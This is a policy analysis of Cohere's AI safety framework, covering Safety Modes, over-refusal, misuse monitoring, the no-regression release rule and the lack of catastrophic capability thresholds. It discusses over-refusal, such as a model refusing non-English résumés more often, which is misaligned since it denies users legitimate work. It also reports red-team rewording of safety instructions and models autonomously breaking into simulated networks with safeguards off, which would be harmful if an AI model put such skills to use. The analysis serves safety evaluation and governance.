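Most of these measures protect the model and customers' data from attackers. Cohere has three separate goals for what its models produce: preventing harmful outputs in the languages its customers use, making models obey the guardrails customers choose, and minimising over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests.

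The first goal has become more demanding since Cohere wrote the framework, because Command A+ supports 48 languages, more than twice as many as earlier models. A model can learn to refuse a request in English but still comply with the same request in a language that has fewer safety examples in the training data. Cohere says it tests outputs in the languages its customers use for business. The framework does not list those languages or set a minimum standard for each, so a customer working in Maltese cannot tell whether Maltese is tested as thoroughly as French.

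Cohere calls the guardrails Safety Modes and launched them with *Introducing Safety Modes* (2024). In the framework, Cohere gives the example of a customer in education or journalism who needs a model to discuss violent historical events and can choose the "contextual" mode. An employer providing a model to a large workforce might prefer "strict", which prohibits profanity, explicit content and violence.

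Cohere's *Safety Modes* documentation illustrates the difference between strict and contextual modes with a request to explain "in gory detail" how people died of the plague. In strict mode the model declines, saying that such details may cause distress, while in contextual mode it begins a detailed account of the disease. Both modes add written safety instructions to the prompt, including one to reject child sexual abuse material. Cohere also builds protections against such core harms into its main Command models, and customers cannot turn them off.

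When a developer connects a model to tools or gives it documents to work from, the system uses contextual mode even if the developer asked for strict mode, an important limitation that Cohere does not mention in the framework. The employer in the framework's example could therefore choose strict mode for a simple chatbot, but not for a more useful assistant that answers questions from company policy documents, one of Cohere's standard examples of business use. Contextual mode still instructs the model to withhold anything that could lead to harm, so the employer mainly loses control over swearing and unpleasant subject matter. Cohere also warns that it has not optimised Safety Modes for Command A Reasoning when reasoning is switched on, and advises customers to monitor that model closely in sensitive settings.

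The third goal conflicts with the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a good filter catches 99% of harmful prompts but wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones. Out of a million prompts, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 safe ones, so about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. A business that pays for a model to do routine work would soon complain about these mistakes.

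Cohere adds that refusals can themselves be harmful. Its example is a model that refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones. A manager reading the summaries may overlook the applicants whose résumés are missing. A company that counted only harmful outputs would miss this problem, and might make it worse by adding stricter filters. Cohere would have to compare refusal rates across languages to find it. It does not publish such rates in the framework, or say how many false refusals it would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

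### Who watches for misuse

Where Cohere has "direct visibility" into the use of its models, it watches for malicious attempts to obtain harmful outputs and revokes the access of accounts that abuse its systems. For private deployments and other companies' cloud platforms, it works with customers so that they "understand and recognize their responsibility" for monitoring.

The table applies this division to Cohere's current services. Some of them are newer than the framework.

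| How the customer uses the model | What Cohere can see | Who monitors for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's hosted platform | Prompts and answers, normally kept for 30 days | Cohere |
| Hosted platform with zero data retention | Usage figures, but no log of prompts or answers | Cohere, less effectively |
| Encrypted Model Vault | Timing and size of requests, but not their content | Not assigned in the framework |
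| Another company's cloud platform | No prompts or answers; some usage figures, depending on the contract | The customer |
| Private deployment | The same | The customer |

The customer is often the right party to monitor use, since a hospital, unlike Cohere, knows which of its employees should be asking about opioid doses. But the framework does not define "appropriate" monitoring or state what Cohere does if a customer fails to carry it out. Cohere also does not require customers to report serious misuse, so two of them could suffer the same attack without Cohere connecting the cases. The role of a cloud provider that stands between Cohere and the customer is also unclear.

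These gaps may affect most of Cohere's business. *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that roughly 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments. The estimate is undated, and revenue is an imperfect measure of use, but the figure suggests that Cohere sees only a small part of what people do with its models.

The encrypted vault fits the framework's division worst. Cohere runs the service, as it does the hosted platform, but has deliberately made itself unable to read the prompts. It could still shut down a vault if someone else reported abuse. Cohere acknowledges in its data commitments that it also cannot monitor in the same way under zero data retention, so it allows that option on its hosted platform only for enterprise customers who make additional commitments about their use. This sensible precaution would have been a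 useful addition to the framework.

Model Vault also hosts models from other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The framework's safeguards for data and training cannot apply to these models because Cohere did not build them.

### Promises and descriptions

Cohere describes its safeguards almost entirely in the present tense: it says it tests, monitors, restricts and updates. A reader who wants to hold the company to the framework needs to separate these descriptions from promises about the future.

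| Kind of statement | Example | What Cohere undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm promise | The framework "will be updated" as Cohere develops new best practices | To revise the document, though by no particular date |
| Description of present practice | Cohere revokes access from accounts that abuse its systems | Nothing explicit about the future |
| Qualified statement | Red teaming exercises "may include independent external parties" | Nothing, since exercises without outsiders would also fit |

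Some statements fall between a promise and a description. Cohere writes that "significant model releases undergo an independent third-party penetration test" before deployment. This reads as a standing rule, and an outsider could ask whether Cohere followed it for Command A+. But Cohere does not define "significant", so it could exempt a smaller model without breaking the rule. The company also considers the risks of particular customer deployments only "where applicable", without saying when that is.

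Companies often write internal policies in the present tense and mean them to last. Customers may have firmer guarantees in their contracts, but the public has only the framework. If Cohere stopped testing in some languages next year, the framework would be out of date, but it would be difficult to show that Cohere had broken a promise.

### Evidence since February 2025

Cohere (2025) later announced, in June 2025, that it had been certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, its counterpart for managing AI. Certification means that an outside body has checked how a company manages these risks, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

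By 30 October 2025 Cohere was signing all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face, according to Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025). People cannot meaningfully inspect a model's weights, so an attacker could tamper with them unnoticed (Google, 2025). A signature lets users check that the files came from the stated publisher and that nobody has altered them since, which protects businesses from downloading a sabotaged copy. It does not stop users from modifying their own copies or reveal poisoned data that entered the model before Cohere signed it. Signing is the kind of new practice that Cohere promised to reflect in updates to the framework, but no update has followed.

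Cohere obtained FedRAMP High authorisation in May 2026 by running its models on Game Warden, an already approved platform from its partner Second Front, and inheriting the platform's security controls. This took under 90 days, whereas the usual route can take years. The authorisation gave US agencies a well-protected place to use Cohere's models, but much of the credit for the controls belongs to Second Front. It first covered Cohere's generative and search models, with the North platform to follow.

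In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported a critical flaw in Terrarium, an open-source sandbox that Cohere had built for running untrusted code, including code written by language models. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, an attacker could break out of the sandbox, take control of the container around it and possibly reach other systems. Cohere published a patch in what it said would be Terrarium's final release. This was a serious security failure, because Terrarium's whole purpose was to isolate untrusted code. It does not show that the containers holding Cohere's models were unsafe, since Terrarium was separate from them.

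In November 2026 Cohere appointed its first chief information security officer, Jaya Baloo, a co-founder of AISLE. BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, had listed Prutha Parikh as Cohere's head of security in 2025, but Cohere named no executive in the framework as responsible for its security controls. Baloo now oversees security across the company, as Cohere (2026) confirmed when it completed the AISLE purchase. Josh Scott reported on the technology news site BetaKit that AISLE's 50 staff joined a workforce of more than 800. But Cohere bought AISLE mainly to sell cyber defence to customers.

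## How Cohere decides a model is ready for release

Cohere considers a new model ready when tests show that it is not significantly worse than earlier ones, and its chief scientist makes the final decision. This rule can catch a model that has become more biased or easier to misuse, but it can miss one that refuses harmful requests as often as before and does far more damage when it complies. Cohere published detailed safety results for Command A, its flagship model of early 2025, but included none in its main documents for Command A+. The published tests do not cover biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous behaviour.

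### The tests

Cohere tests its models throughout development. When a model is close to launch, the company's modelling organisation runs a final evaluation of performance and safety. This evaluation relies partly on public benchmarks, and Cohere says it publishes those benchmark results.

The framework's example of such a benchmark is BOLD, short for Biases in Open-ended Language Generation. According to Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024), it contains nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Each prompt is the opening of an English sentence, which the model completes. Software scores the completions for toxicity, sentiment (how positive the tone is) and regard (how respectfully the text portrays a group). Lower regard scores for completions about women than for those about men, for example, are evidence of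 gender bias.

Cohere reported that Command R and Command R+ showed a lack of bias overall and very rarely produced toxic text, though the two differed somewhat on gender and religion. On the same page, it advised against using either model on its own to make decisions about employment, housing or financial services. A good score on the BOLD benchmark is therefore not enough to approve a model for hiring. BOLD measures the tone of short English passages, but a recruiter needs to know whether the model summarises two equally good résumés equally well.

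Cohere red-teams its models during development and after launch to look for problems that a fixed benchmark may miss, and it bases the exercises on realistic uses. In one exercise, testers reworded a model's safety instructions to see whether it would still follow them. Cohere turned the resulting data into a permanent test and ran it on later versions. This is a good practice because it helps Cohere notice if a known weakness returns.

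Before major releases, an outside firm also penetration-tests the containers that hold the models, and Cohere fixes the vulnerabilities the tests reveal. The tests cover whether an intruder could break into or out of a container, but not what the model inside would help a user do.

Customers can add their own tests, and Cohere helps with these on request. A bank might use documents that resemble its own to check whether a model reveals one client's details to another. Cohere writes that the judgement of whether a model is acceptable "must be adapted to the customer context". A business customer can therefore decide for itself whether a model Cohere has released is acceptable, but when Cohere publishes a model's weights, many people will use the model without a second check.

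### Who has the final say

Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist, who bases it on the final evaluations. Phil Blunsom was chief scientist when Cohere published the framework. An older company page, *We’re building the future of language AI*, also lists him as senior vice president for generative modelling, so the person who approved releases had also been in charge of building the models.

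Six months later, Blunsom became chief technology officer and Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research at Meta, became Cohere's first chief AI officer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*. Pineau directs research and product development, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. The same article calls Blunsom the "former chief scientist". Pineau was still chief AI officer in May 2026, when Mila, a Quebec AI research institute, announced a partnership with Cohere.

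Cohere does not appear to have publicly named a new chief scientist, so it is unclear who now approves releases. Blunsom may have kept the authority in the new role, or it may have passed to Pineau, whose responsibilities seem the closest match. The chief executive could also have given it to someone else. Because the authority is delegated, Cohere could move it without a public announcement, but the framework still assigns it to the chief scientist.

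The modelling organisation runs the final evaluation. Marc Gendron-Bellemare is a vice president there, according to Mila's profile of him. Cohere's new chief information security officer has no part in releases under the framework, which predates the position.

Letting a senior scientist decide makes sense because that person can understand the test results, and because naming a single role makes it clear who is responsible for a bad release. But an executive who leads model development also has reasons to want the model out on time. Cohere's framework does not require a second approval from someone outside model development, or describe what happens if a tester disagrees with the decision.

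### The no-regression rule

Cohere considers a model safe and secure to launch when tests demonstrate "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", meaning that no results have become significantly worse. It calls this rule its "bright line", a term that usually means a limit clear enough to apply without much judgement.

Just before this, Cohere says it investigates and mitigates "any" performance regressions before deployment, which looks like a stricter standard. The two statements are compatible if Cohere looks into every regression but holds back a model only for a significant one. The earlier statement could also mean that staff must reduce every regression, though not necessarily to zero.

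Cohere's rule compares a new model with earlier ones, whereas a capability threshold applies regardless of how earlier models behaved. A model can therefore pass one and fail the other. Whether Cohere's rule could still count as a threshold under the Seoul pledge is a separate question.

### A slow decline

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's first model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the company treats a fall of up to one percentage point as insignificant. The refusal rate then falls by exactly one point with each of the next ten releases.

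| Release | Refusal score | Fall since previous release | Fall since first model | Harmful requests answered, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | – | – | 50 |
| 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point | 60 |
| 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points | 70 |
| 5 | 90% | 1 point | 5 points | 100 |
| 10 | 85% | 1 point | 10 points | 150 |

If the company compares each model only with the one before, all ten pass, even though the last answers three times as many harmful requests as the first. If it compares each model with the first instead, the second release fails, so the company would have to stop the decline almost as soon as it began.

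Cohere refers to previously launched "versions", in the plural. This most naturally means that a new model must match all of them, which would catch the decline. But it could also mean that each model in a series should match its own predecessor.

A capability threshold might not reveal this decline, because it measures what a model can do, and only how reliably the model refuses has changed. If the model had already crossed a threshold, it would need safeguards of a certain strength, so the company would notice the decline. Below the threshold, a company that relied on thresholds alone could let refusals get worse indefinitely.

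### A more capable model with the same safety scores

Suppose an old model and a new model each receive 1,000 requests for help with hacking. Both refuse 95% of them, so each answers 50. The old model's answers work 10% of the time, which gives 5 usable attacks. The new model is twice as good at hacking, so its answers work 20% of the time, which gives 10.

The new model passes the no-regression rule because its refusal rate has not changed. It may even look better overall, since the skill that doubled the number of attacks also helps honest programmers and raises the model's coding scores. To keep the number of attacks at 5, the company would have to raise the refusal rate to 97.5%, but the rule requires only that it stay at 95%. If the company set a capability threshold at a 15% success rate, the new model would exceed it and need stronger safeguards.

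Something similar may have happened with Command A+, which scored about eight times as high as Cohere's earlier Command A Reasoning on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard. Hackers also work at the command line, so a jump this large is a good reason to run a hacking test, but under the no-regression rule it counts only as an improvement. The benchmark does not test hacking itself, so the jump does not show that Command A+ is eight times better at attacks.

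Cohere could close this gap by measuring hacking ability directly and treating any increase as a regression. This rule would catch the new model in the example, but it would also block many useful models, because a model that gets better at finding bugs to fix usually gets better at finding bugs to exploit. Cohere would soon have to decide how much hacking ability is acceptable with its existing safeguards, and that limit would be a capability threshold.

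### Choosing the baseline

Even for ordinary safety tests, the result depends on which earlier model Cohere uses as the baseline. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) gives the rates of safe responses to prompts about child sexual exploitation and abuse as 87.5% for Command A and 67.0% for Command R7B, a much smaller model. A new small model that scored 75% would be 8 points better than Command R7B but 12.5 points worse than Command A. Cohere does not explain in the framework which comparison would determine whether the model is released.

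Small models usually do worse on such tests, so it is reasonable to compare them with models of similar size. But a small model that does better than its predecessor can still give users abusive material.

Some abilities have no baseline. Cohere can test refusals in the languages it added with Command A+, but it has no reliable earlier scores for comparison because its older models were not designed for those languages. North Mini Code, Cohere's first model of its kind, also had no direct predecessor. In such cases Cohere must decide what is good enough without using the rule, and whatever it accepts becomes the baseline for the next model.

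The choice of test prompts can also favour the new model. Cohere built Command A's over-refusal test by red teaming an older model, Command R+ Refresh. This is a sensible way to find difficult prompts, but it makes the older model a poor baseline. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 10% of safe prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts the old model refused, the old model would answer 0% and the new one about 90%, though they are equally good. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller. Cohere could avoid it by also comparing the models on prompts not selected this way.

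### What "significant" means

Cohere does not define "significant regression". "Significant" could have its statistical meaning, too large to be plausibly due to chance. In that case, the size of the test matters a great deal.

Suppose an old model refuses 95% of harmful prompts. If Cohere tests the old and new models on 200 prompts each and treats the results as independent samples, the new model's score must fall by about 4.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 20,000 prompts each, a fall of 0.43 points is enough. A company that wanted to pass could therefore use a small test, which would miss every one-point fall in the earlier example. Comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts one by one would detect smaller changes, but the number of prompts would still matter.

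"Significant" could instead mean large enough to matter. This definition seems more useful, but it needs a different limit for each harm. A one-point increase might be acceptable for mild profanity but would not be for instructions for child abuse.

Cohere used 500 metrics to guide the development of Command A. If an unchanged model took 500 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 25 would still show a significant change. Someone has to decide which results reflect real changes and which metrics can stop a release. Cohere may have good internal rules for this, but it hasn't published them, so outsiders cannot tell where the bright line is.

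As with penetration tests, it is unclear which releases are significant enough for the rule to cover. The rule might not cover a compressed copy, a small update or a specialised model.

### Why the rule is still useful

The no-regression rule suits the way Cohere builds models. For Command A, separate teams trained expert models for areas such as code, mathematics and safety. Cohere then merged the experts by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The weights must add up to one, so giving more weight to the code expert leaves less for the others. In *Command A*, Cohere reports that raising an expert's weight usually improves performance in that expert's area, but that the losses elsewhere are much less predictable. A team trying to improve coding could therefore weaken safety by accident, and would need to compare the new model with earlier ones to find out.

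A company can also apply Cohere's rule without a forecast, because it only has to run the same test on a new model and an earlier one. Setting a capability threshold requires judging which abilities could lead to disaster and how much of each would be too much, and experts disagree about both.

The rule also has the advantage of applying to every significant release. A policy based only on catastrophic thresholds may have no effect on a model that is far below them, even if that model has become more racist or more willing to write malware. Most people who use AI at work are much more likely to be affected by such problems than by a biological weapon.

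Outsiders can also partly test this rule. Cohere has published the weights of Command A and Command A+, so a researcher with the right hardware could give both models the same harmful prompts and compare the answers. A large fall in refusals would be evidence that Cohere had broken the rule. By contrast, checking a promise about an internal capability threshold often depends on tests and safeguards that only the company can see.

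These are strengths, and a company could use both the no-regression rule to protect against declines in everyday safety and thresholds to deal with growth in dangerous abilities.

### Published results for Command A

*Command A* contains the fullest safety results Cohere has published for a recent flagship model. Cohere tested five kinds of harmful content: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. It ran these tests without its usual safety instructions in the prompt, to imitate use outside Cohere's services. This makes the tests more demanding, and it is relevant because anyone can download the model's weights.

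In the absolute safety test, Cohere gave the model prompts that might draw out unsafe content, and another language model judged the answers. The overall result is the average score across the five categories.

| Category | Safe responses from Command A |
|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 89.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 87.5% |
| Misinformation | 67.9% |
| Self-harm and sexual content | About 53% on average (calculated from the other figures) |
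| Overall | 70.4% |

Command A came third among the large models tested, closely behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct. That was competitive in early 2025, but nearly 30% of its responses were unsafe, including one in eight on child sexual exploitation and abuse. The prompts were chosen to provoke unsafe answers, so ordinary users would see such answers far less often. The no-regression rule sets no minimum score, so a successor that did equally badly would still satisfy it.

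Cohere also compared models in pairs, with a panel of language models choosing the safer answer. Command A beat all its competitors in this test. When two answers were equally safe, the panel chose the one of higher quality, so the result partly measures how well the model writes. The panel agreed with human annotators 77.7% of the time. After a correction for chance, agreement was only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

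The fairness test is closer to how businesses use the models. Cohere asked models to summarise how well a résumé matched a job, changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, and checked whether the summaries differed in reading ease, subjectivity or regard. Command A showed no meaningful differences by gender and failed about 1% of the tests for race. Command R7B also did well on gender but failed around 4% of the tests for race. These results are good evidence about discriminatory résumé summaries, the first of the framework's four example harms. But the test covers only part of a hiring system, and Cohere acknowledges that most of the unfairness can arise earlier, when software selects which résumés to show.

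Cohere tested whether Command A answered the requests each Safety Mode allows and refused those it forbids. In both modes, any competing model in the comparison that did better than Command A on one measure did worse on the other.

None of the five content categories covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model acting on its own. Cohere did measure related skills as part of its performance testing. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Command A scored 26.8%, up from 17.0% for Command R+ Refresh. Such a score may indicate some hacking ability, but the test does not measure whether the model could carry out an attack or would agree to try.

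### Missing results for Command A+

Cohere published much less about the safety of Command A+. In the model's documentation, the company says it filtered toxic and harmful content out of the training data, but it gives no safety test results. The model card from Cohere Labs has none either, and the launch post covers reasoning, coding, languages, images and speed. Cohere may have run the full final evaluation, but readers cannot tell from these documents whether Command A+ passed the no-regression rule.

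This fits poorly with the framework, in which Cohere says it evaluates new versions on benchmarks like BOLD and publishes the results. The omission matters more for Command A+ than for Command A, because the newer model is better at using tools and its licence lets anyone use it commercially.

Cohere also released Command A+ at three levels of compression, which reduces the hardware it needs. Cohere Labs found negligible differences between the versions in benchmark quality and performance, and it recommends the most compressed one for most uses. Compression can change which requests a model refuses as well as how capable it is, so each version needs its own safety test.

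## Why Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities

Cohere sets no thresholds for catastrophic capabilities because, in February 2025, it considered the research on them too immature to rely on. The criticism was largely fair for studies on biological weapons at the time. Researchers have since run better studies, with mixed results. A UK government institute has also found that the strongest models can break into a well-secured simulated network by themselves. Cohere's conclusion was doubtful from the start, because a company can decide how it would respond to a dangerous ability without knowing how likely its models are to acquire it.

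### The argument in the framework

Cohere begins its argument by noting that other companies set thresholds for risks "described as catastrophic or severe". Its examples are capabilities related to radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, and self-replication (a model making working copies of itself).

Cohere then objects that studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It says many lack a clear threat model or a developed way of testing one. Its only example is research on biological risk, which it criticises for not following all the steps after somebody obtains information, and for not systematically comparing language models with other sources, such as the internet. These omissions would matter because a person with good instructions may still fail in the laboratory, and a model adds little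 danger if a search engine gives the same help.

Cohere concludes that its own assurance should focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It grants that long-term risks are important to consider and says researchers need more reliable ways to assess them. But it does not say what finding would persuade it to set a threshold.

Cohere draws a broad conclusion from one example. It cites no research on nuclear weapons, autonomy or self-replication, and the passage does not mention large cyberattacks, which METR found to be among the most common threat models in other companies' policies. The omission is important because hacking is easier to test than most catastrophic abilities. Researchers can build a practice network and see whether the model breaks in.

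### The biorisk paper

Cohere supports its criticism of the biological research by linking to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024). Three of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research lab: Aidan Peppin, Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst, and Sara Hooker, who then headed the lab. Most of the others came from universities, and two came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which also commented on the framework.

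The review examines two ways AI might increase biological risk. In the first, a language model helps someone find information and plan an attack. Peppin and colleagues discuss four studies of this: an exercise with students by Soice and colleagues, a trial by the research organisation RAND, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models.

| Study | Participants | Compared with internet access alone? | Finding |
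|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9–12 | No | Potential for models to help |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant help |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant help |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | "Minor uplift", of unclear statistical significance |

Three of the four studies compared language models with the internet, so the paper only weakly supports Cohere's complaint that such comparisons were missing. The complaint is still partly defensible because of the word "systematically", since three separate trials are not a systematic programme of research. The comparisons were also small, so a result that is not statistically significant can mean either that the models gave no help or that the study had too few participants to detect the help they gave.

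The paper supports Cohere's other complaint much better. An attacker has to go from an idea to a design, then produce the organism, test it and release it. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study connecting a language model's information to the later steps, which require equipment, materials and practical skill. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access.

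In the second route, attackers use specialised AI tools trained on biological data to design something more harmful. The review finds that these tools are still unreliable, training data are scarce, and using the tools well takes expertise, so the risk will probably come mainly from states and other sophisticated users. This route is less relevant to Cohere, which sells general-purpose language models.

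Peppin and colleagues conclude that current models do not pose an immediate biological risk. They recommend directing attention to models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, which is probably the paper's best support for Cohere's position. But they write that their findings "should not be misinterpreted as a dismissal" of the danger, and that dismissing it would be irresponsible. They call for continual assessment of new generations of advanced AI, particularly those trained on biological data. Cohere's published safety tests include no such assessment. Peppin and colleagues criticise thresholds based on computing power but do not advise companies against setting thresholds for dangerous abilities.

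### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

Cohere's public doubts about thresholds began with a different kind of threshold, which uses training compute to decide which models need more scrutiny. Governments liked compute thresholds because developers can estimate compute early and outsiders can check it. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul pledge, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

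Hooker's main argument was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. With better data and training methods, a small model can beat a much larger one. Aya 23 8B, from Cohere's lab, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by using more compute for each answer, which the total for training compute does not include. Hooker added that nobody had justified the particular limits in the American and European rules. She argued that because hardly any model in use exceeded these limits, they directed attention towards future dangers when existing models already posed considerable risks.

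Cohere turned the essay into a briefing for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which was more favorable to thresholds in general than the framework would be. Cohere called them "a useful tool" for setting limits on risk and triggering safeguards, and pointed to successful examples in healthcare and aviation, where good evidence links the measure to the harm. A footnote quotes the Seoul pledge's requirement to set thresholds for intolerable risks, with a note that the briefing deals only with compute. So Cohere knew about the requirement in July 2024 but took no position on it in the briefing.

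Much of Hooker's critique does not apply to capability thresholds, because it concerns the compute used to train a model rather than what the finished model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a more distant one. If small models can become dangerous without much compute, as Hooker feared, developers have reason to test their abilities directly. She also did not reject every threshold, and proposed limits that adjust automatically to the models released each year and an index combining several measures.

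In her essay, Hooker also listed bias, toxicity and disinformation among the "known harms" of AI, and biological risk, cyber threats and loss of control among the "unknown risks". She asked how to divide limited resources between present and possible future harms. The framework Cohere wrote seven months later concentrates on the known harms.

The debate about compute has continued since then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed the European limit by the end of 2028, which supports Hooker's objection to fixed numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still draws on her point about computation after training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), however, defends compute as one regulatory tool among many, supplemented by capability thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also calls thresholds "often imperfect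 but necessary" and advises policymakers to revise them as technology changes.

### Biological evidence since the framework

A study run in the summer of 2025 at least partly addressed both of the omissions Cohere had complained about. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a real laboratory on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

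Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the outcome that the researchers had chosen in advance. It did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the data, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62 means the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

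Too few people finished for the trial to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from about 7% to 12%. They also provided the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks, so even this study did not cover the whole chain. They caution that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

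A later analysis of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the models' own mistakes explain part of the result. One task included a planning step that participants could do on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as succeeding at this step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could work. Twelve people in the group completed the task. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore perhaps 41% (12 of 29), about double the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

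The 41% could be too high for novices in general, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, lack of practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect future trials to find more benefit from AI. Only a new trial can show how much more.

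AI already helped far more with work on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The exact multiple may not hold for other novices, because ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and some of the 57 had experience in writing prompts or evaluating language models. The evidence that AI helped is still fairly convincing, since even the low end of the uncertainty range was a 2.6-fold improvement.

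The two studies are compatible because people can get much better answers from a model and still fail to carry out the procedure. Scientists disagree about how long this difficulty will protect against misuse. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, biosecurity researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so society should not rely on attackers being inexperienced. This is expert judgement, not an experiment, but it challenges an important assumption in the paper Cohere cites.

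Some developers have acted before the disagreement is settled. Anthropic ran trials in which novices used its models over an extended period, and found that the models gave notable help with planning to acquire biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, this finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. Cohere would probably have called this evidence immature, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials of this kind had extremely small samples, sometimes only eight to ten people.

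In September 2026 Anthropic also announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is the company's own account and does not establish that Claude made a weapon more likely, but it concerns something a developer observed in practice. Cohere would have trouble making a similar observation because it sees so little of how people use its models. If Cohere waits until a risk is observable, some risks may stay out of scope only because it cannot observe them.

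### Cyberattacks

The argument that testing methods are immature is much weaker for cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model tries to take over. Each test covers a long sequence of steps, so it comes closer to the analysis of whole chains that Cohere wanted than a set of biology questions does.

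The results have changed quickly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. It was the first model to do so, and AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, with no security team responding, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

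AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest network in every completed run. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

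This test also had important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no defenders were watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Taking over one simulated company is far from a catastrophe, and the tests do not compare attackers who use AI with skilled attackers who don't. They do measure whether a model can carry out a long attack without human help, and the results can differ between models. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network that both Astra models solved.

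AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, it would have grown about 25-fold in the almost 22 months since Cohere published its framework. This figure is rough, but a February 2025 judgement about the maturity of the evidence is clearly out of date for cyber risk.

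Autonomous hacking is therefore now measurable, just as finding software flaws is, and Cohere could start testing for it without changing its principle.

### Thresholds without forecasts

Even if all the research were still immature, that would not mean a company should have no thresholds. A capability threshold is a conditional promise, which a company can make without predicting whether the condition will ever be met, just as a hospital can plan for a power cut without estimating when one will happen.

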